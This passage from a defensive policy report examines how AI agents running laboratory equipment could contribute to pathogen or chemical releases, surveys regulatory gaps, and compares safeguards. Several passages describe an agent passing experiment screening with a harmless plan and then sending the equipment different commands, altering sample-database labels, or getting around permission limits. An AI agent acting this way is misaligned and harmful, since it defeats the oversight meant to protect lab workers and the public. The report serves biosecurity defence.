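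A robot could do many of these steps without anyone holding a needle or putting their face near the sample. If AI-run equipment replaced enough manual work, it might prevent more infections than attacks on it would cause, but nobody has the data to make that comparison yet. The outcome would also depend on whether the robot's controls were kept separate from the ventilation.

Ventilation has a limited role in most escapes because of their usual causes. Inward airflow doesn't prevent a needlestick injury or keep an infected worker from going home. An attack on building controls would remove a layer of protection that most recorded escapes never tested. However, that layer has nearly always been working, so we can't tell from the record how many more people would have been infected without it.

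### Has a cyberattack ever caused an escape?

None of the escapes in these reviews is known to have begun with a cyberattack. Blacksell and colleagues attribute 10 of 16 escapes to procedural errors and one, at Pirbright, to an engineering failure, and give no cause for the other five. The 71 events that Manheim and Lewis list include accidents, missing samples and deliberate attacks with pathogens, but no cyberattacks. The intruders at Oxford in 2021 reached a laboratory's equipment, but the laboratory wasn't high-containment and nobody reported a release.

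This is good evidence that cyberattacks have not been a common cause, but weaker evidence that they have never been one. Blacksell and colleagues had no category for cyberattacks, so their review might list a hacked ventilation system as an engineering failure or an unknown cause. Many of the older incidents also happened before laboratories had networked building controls.

Known incidents are probably a small share of the total. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents. When Manheim and Lewis compared their list with an earlier review of medical papers, only three of their 71 events appeared in it. The rest came from sources such as government documents, news reports and requests for public records. A hacked laboratory would have another reason to keep quiet, because an announcement might attract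 other attackers.

The cause of even a large outbreak can remain unknown. In 1977, an influenza virus infected millions of people around the world. Researchers are nearly certain that human activity introduced it, but they still can't say whether it came from a vaccine trial, a laboratory accident or a deliberate release. In 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after working one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. According to Manheim and Lewis, how the virus reached her is still a matter of conjecture.

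Even if the record were complete, ten years without an escape caused by a cyberattack would be compatible with an average rate of up to about one every three years worldwide (at 95% confidence). The past rate also reflects what attackers wanted and were able to do. Ransomware gangs had little reason to tamper with a laboratory's ventilation, and until 2026 no AI agent had shown it could get through a simulated industrial network by itself.

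### Escapes that begin with a wrong label

An agent might contribute to an escape without interfering with the ventilation. The researcher in Singapore was working with West Nile virus and could not take precautions against the SARS virus in the same sample, because nobody knew it was there. Garbuglia and colleagues list poor record-keeping and inadequate training among the laboratory's problems.

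A similar mix-up happened at the CDC in 2014, when staff contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with the dangerous H5N1 strain and sent it to another government laboratory. The recipients discovered the contamination, and Blacksell and colleagues record no infections. The recipients worked in a high-containment laboratory, which gave them some protection from a virus they weren't expecting.

Crawford and colleagues warn that a cyberattack on the sample database could have the same effect. They found no public record of this happening in a high-containment laboratory, although samples mislabelled for other reasons have put workers at risk there.

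An AI agent is more likely to have access to the sample database than to the fans, because laboratories give agents database access to plan experiments. A wrong entry could lead someone to handle a dangerous sample under weaker protection, and no alarm would sound because the air pressure would be normal and every door would be shut. A laboratory can reduce the risk by letting the agent read the records of dangerous samples but not change them. It can also test what is in a tube, without relying on the database, before anyone handles it under weaker protection.

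## What do safety rules require, and where do they leave gaps?

A laboratory's operator is normally responsible for preventing releases, but few laws require operators to protect equipment from dangerous network commands. The strictest US rules on pathogens mostly require laboratories to control physical access and protect records. US process-safety law exempts most laboratory chemicals, and the EU's rules against tampering with machines don't apply until 20 January 2027. As of December 2026, no binding rule in these areas seems to deal specifically with AI agents that run laboratory equipment.

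### Pathogens in the United States

The strictest US rules apply to the pathogens and toxins known as select agents. A laboratory that holds one must register with the government and write plans for security, biosafety and emergencies. It must review the plans every year and test them with drills. Everyone with access to a select agent needs federal approval, which follows a background check and lasts at most three years.

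The rules in the eCFR require a laboratory to isolate the systems that manage its security from outside connections, or to let only authorised users connect. Users may have only the access their role requires. The laboratory must also install software updates and guard against malicious programs. These duties mostly concern the systems that control entry to the laboratory and the records of what it holds, and they don't mention laboratory instruments or ventilation.

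Two broader rules may fill this gap. The security plan as a whole must protect against a release, and the containment procedures must be good enough to contain the pathogen. If an outsider could stop a laboratory's fans over the internet, the laboratory would arguably be breaking both rules. But staff and inspectors are more likely to check a requirement that is listed than one they have to infer.

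CDC and APHIS run the select agent programme. Their *Information Systems Security Controls Guidance* (2017) tells laboratories to secure their control systems, including power, water and ventilation, against deliberate or accidental interference. Laboratories should assess the risks to these systems, write procedures, train staff and plan updates. The guidance doesn't discuss laboratory instruments, and guidance normally explains the law rather than adding to it.

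Some of the advice in the Federal Select Agent Program's *Information Systems Security Controls Guidance* (2012) is outdated. It places control systems on the laboratory's ordinary network, behind the same firewall and antivirus software as its computers, so an intruder who got past that firewall could try to reach the ventilation too. It also lists BlackBerrys among the devices to watch. The guidance's web page lists its last revision as May 2017 and the last review of the page as January 2021.

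The rules are stronger on mislabeled samples. Laboratories must record who moves each stored sample and when, and approved staff must immediately report any sign that someone has altered the inventory. These requirements would help if an AI agent changed the entry for a known select agent, but less if a dangerous sample had entered the building under a harmless name, because that sample would not be in the inventory.

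The rules are also written for human users. "Access" includes the ability to carry, use or manipulate a select agent, which could describe an AI agent that controls a robot arm. But an AI agent can't pass a background check. Regulators might treat the people who instruct it as the ones with access, though the text is unclear on this. The rules also require the official responsible for compliance to have a physical presence at the laboratory, so nobody could do that job entirely remotely.

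The US biosafety manual covers many more laboratories than the select agent rules, but even those rules say only that laboratories "should consider" the manual. For biosafety level 3 laboratories, the manual calls for a design that keeps airflow from reversing if ventilation fails, and a visible airflow indicator at the entrance. Both would help protect people during an attack, but the manual presents them as protection against breakdowns. It doesn't require the indicator to work independently of the building's network.

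### Pathogens in the European Union

EU law covers the subject in two directives. The one on biological agents at work, from 2000, requires employers to assess the risks and use containment that suits the pathogen. At the highest containment level, this includes filtered air and a laboratory kept at lower pressure than its surroundings. The directive doesn't cover attacks on the network that controls the ventilation fans.

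The second directive, NIS2, requires important organisations in many sectors to manage the cybersecurity risks to their network and information systems, a term broad enough to include a networked instrument. They must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

NIS2 covers research organisations above a certain size, mainly those doing applied research for commercial use. It excludes educational institutions unless a national government chooses to include them. A university laboratory may therefore have to follow strict rules on air filters without being required by NIS2 to protect the computer that runs the fans.

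International guidance goes further but has no legal force. The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on laboratory biosecurity recommends that the committees overseeing biosafety also oversee information security. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (Zhang, 2026) lists ISO 35001, the main international standard for managing biological risk, as voluntary. The paper's plan for a national programme leaves cyber risk assessment to the last stage, after at least three years, because it depends on other systems being in place and may be too expensive for poorer countries. It makes sense for formal audits to wait until then, but a laboratory can disconnect an unnecessary remote control in an afternoon.

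### Chemicals

Bench chemistry in the United States mostly falls under OSHA's laboratory standard, because process-safety law exempts or doesn't cover the small quantities involved. The standard requires employers to write a chemical hygiene plan and keep fume hoods working properly. The plan must say which operations need prior approval, and a laboratory could use this requirement to list the steps that an AI agent may not start alone. But the standard dates from 1990 and protects employees from exposure, and it doesn't require anyone to consider a cyberattack.

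OSHA's process-safety rules, issued in 1992, apply to sites that hold at least a threshold amount of a listed chemical. These sites must analyse what could go wrong and maintain their safety equipment, but the rules don't explicitly require the analysis to include cyberattacks.

Under the US Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, sites with more than set amounts of certain chemicals had to report them to the Department of Homeland Security. Sites that the department judged high-risk had to write security plans, which included protecting control systems from cyberattack, and federal inspectors checked the plans. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023, when the programme covered about 3,200 sites, and doesn't appear to have restored that authority since. The government can still offer advice, but sites don't have to take it.

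The lapse makes little difference to ordinary bench work in a laboratory, because the programme largely left laboratory chemicals out when it assessed the danger of a release. It matters more for the pilot plants and bulk stores on research sites.

### Machines

The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to ensure that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, does not lead to a hazardous situation. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to create a hazard. Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software and data from accidental or deliberate corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in that software.

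These are useful requirements, but they leave several gaps for laboratories:

- They apply to machines that makers put on the EU market from the start date. A laboratory can keep using an older instrument.
- The regulation excludes machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, so some custom-built equipment will escape it.
- A maker can't know what a customer will put in the machine. A robot arm that obeys an authorised command to tip over a bottle is working as designed.

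A laboratory that substantially modifies an older machine can take on the manufacturer's duties if the change creates a new hazard. Connecting an AI agent to an old robot arm might count as such a change if it requires new protective equipment, but this probably depends on the machine.

Industrial cybersecurity standards give more practical detail than these laws. Under ISA/IEC 62443, the best-known family of standards, operators should segment their networks according to how much protection the equipment needs, and keep safety equipment separate from the equipment it protects. That is better advice for a laboratory than the 2017 US guidance on select agents.

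The operator then chooses one of four security levels for each zone, based on the attacker it expects. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse. Level 2 assumes an intruder with simple methods and general skills, level 3 adds knowledge of industrial systems, and level 4 adds extensive resources. AI makes this choice harder because it can supply knowledge that an intruder lacks, as it did in Monterrey. A laboratory that chose level 2 because it didn't expect an attack by anyone who knows industrial systems should probably reconsider.

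The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and they were written for factories. A university group with six instruments may have nobody who can apply them.

### The Moroccan pilot

Little evidence exists on whether laboratories do any of this. In *Evaluating laboratory cyberbiosecurity capacity in Morocco*, Linder, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) tested a questionnaire in seven laboratories, including ones at a university, a hospital and a drug company. They added 57 questions on cyber risks to an existing biosafety questionnaire, making 258 in total. Teams from each laboratory answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" over about six weeks in 2025.

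The researchers counted a question as a problem if at least three of the seven laboratories could not answer "yes". Of the 57 cyber questions, 53 (93%) were problems, compared with 76 of the other 201 (38%). These laboratories were much better prepared for ordinary biological hazards than for attacks on their computers.

None of the seven laboratories could confirm that it had identified the main hazards where its physical equipment meets its digital systems, or that it had a plan for responding to a cyber incident. Six could not confirm that anyone on the staff was responsible for cyber risks to biological work. Of the 14 most widespread gaps, 12 concerned people, policies and training rather than technology. Laboratories could close some of the worst gaps quickly and at little cost by naming a responsible person and writing a plan.

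The results are only a rough guide. The researchers favoured laboratories with high containment or American research partners, so the seven they chose don't represent laboratories across Morocco or elsewhere. Nobody checked the answers independently. Counting "not applicable" as a gap probably overstates the problem, because a university's central IT department may handle security without the laboratory knowing how. Linder and colleagues also acknowledge that "yes" isn't always the safer answer, for example when the question is whether outsiders can get into the laboratory's systems.

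The participants worried most about data leaks through subcontractors, shared printers and stolen equipment. Sabotage of equipment wasn't among their greatest concerns. Their joint action plan had eight items, on matters such as training, data sharing and personal email, but none specifically addressed dangerous commands to equipment. Those priorities may well be right for a diagnostic laboratory with few automated machines, but they would be less suitable for one about to install an AI agent.

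### Can screening catch a harmful experiment?

James Zou, a Stanford researcher who wrote a commentary on AutoDNA for *Nature*, argues that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity". Operational safety means that an experiment runs without dangerous errors, while biosecurity here means preventing people from using the laboratory to cause harm. AutoDNA first tests its code in a simulation, which Turner says might catch a mistake such as taking a measurement before the sample is in the instrument. A harmful experiment would also pass the simulation if every step worked.

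Zou therefore recommends screening proposed experiments before the laboratory runs them. Some screening by purpose already happens. The select agent rules require government approval for a short list of experiments. Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* summarises a new US policy under which researchers, their institutions and federal agencies must identify the riskiest biological research before it receives public money. They must consider the possible consequences of the work rather than relying on a limited list of pathogens.

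Review at the funding stage doesn't suit a laboratory where an agent chooses new experiments every day. It also misses work that needs no federal money, a gap that Zhang identified in an earlier version of the US policy. Automated laboratories would need to screen each new proposal as it arrives.

That could produce many false alarms. As a made-up example, suppose that one proposal in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a screening program catches 90% of dangerous proposals but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, it would flag about 100 harmless ones and, on average, 0.9 dangerous ones. Fewer than one in 100 flagged proposals would be dangerous, so reviewers might stop reading them carefully.

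Zou's distinction doesn't fully cover sabotage, because an agent could submit a harmless plan, pass the screening and then send the equipment different commands. The laboratory would also have to check that each command matched the approved plan, and run that check where the agent could not alter it.

Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist whom *Nature* interviewed about AutoDNA, objected that people who set up an AutoDNA experiment are no longer "in the loop". Haibo Chen, one of the system's creators, replied that the laboratory would need its own biosafety and biosecurity plan, including steps that a person must authorise and a way to monitor and pause experiments. These controls are sensible, but Chen did not report testing them. Pausing also helps only if the experiment can safely be left unfinished.

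Turner suggests testing the complete system, including whether the screening recognises risky or prohibited experiments before they run. Testers could do this with the machines disconnected, so that a proposal that the screening missed would cause no harm.

### Which proposals would help most?

The main proposals act on different links in the chain from access to release.

| Proposal | Link it acts on | Main cost | Main objection |
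|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions for agents | Reaching the equipment | Setting up accounts and firewalls, and less flexibility | An agent may get around software limits |
| Screening of experiments | Harmful command | Expert time and false alarms | Misses harmful commands outside the approved plan |
| Human approval of hazardous steps | Harmful command | Delays, especially at night | Reviewers may approve without thinking |
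| Hardwired safeguards | Failure of the barriers | New parts and regular testing | Each one covers only certain hazards |
| Incident reporting | None directly, but it helps improve them all | Staff time and embarrassment | Laboratories may not report |

Limiting permissions probably gives the most protection for the money. It prevents an account from misusing equipment it doesn't need, such as the ventilation, whether the cause is a mistake, a planted instruction or an agent persisting with a task. The select agent rules already limit human users' access in this way. The laboratory loses some flexibility, though. AutoDNA switched to another heater when the first was busy, which an agent with access to only one heater couldn't do. After the break-ins of 2026, account settings alone aren't enough, so the cost should include a separate network zone.

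Permissions don't help when the agent needs the dangerous machine for its work. A hardwired cut-out can then prevent the worst outcome, but a fixed limit has to be set above the temperature of the hottest legitimate experiment. If an oven sometimes needs to run at 140 °C, a cut-out at 150 °C won't protect a sample that becomes dangerous at 90 °C. Staff could instead set an adjustable cut-out by hand for each experiment, though they would sometimes forget.

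Human approval can cover that case because a person can consider the particular sample, but it only works for a small number of steps. At 10 seconds each, approving the 11,382 operations in AutoDNA's longest experiment would take nearly 32 hours. A laboratory could require approval only when a step exceeds a set temperature, pressure or quantity, or uses a material on a hazard list. Approval won't stop an intruder who sends commands directly to the machine, so it can't replace the other two measures.

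Incident reporting could prevent repeat accidents and supply the missing data on how often agents send dangerous commands, though it would not stop the first accident. Existing rules mostly require reports only after serious harm. OSHA, for example, requires employers to report a work-related death within eight hours and an amputation or hospital admission within 24. If an agent sent a command to overheat a vessel and a safety cut-out prevented it, the incident would usually go unreported.

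Laboratories may also keep such events quiet because they fear legal claims. Aviation has a similar problem, and NASA has run a confidential reporting system for it since 1976. Pilots and others can report their mistakes, and in many cases the regulator won't penalise them for an unintentional violation. A laboratory version could record what the agent requested, what stopped it and what the equipment held, without naming the laboratory. Laboratories would first have to examine their own incidents, and six of the seven in Morocco could not confirm that they did so after a cyber incident.
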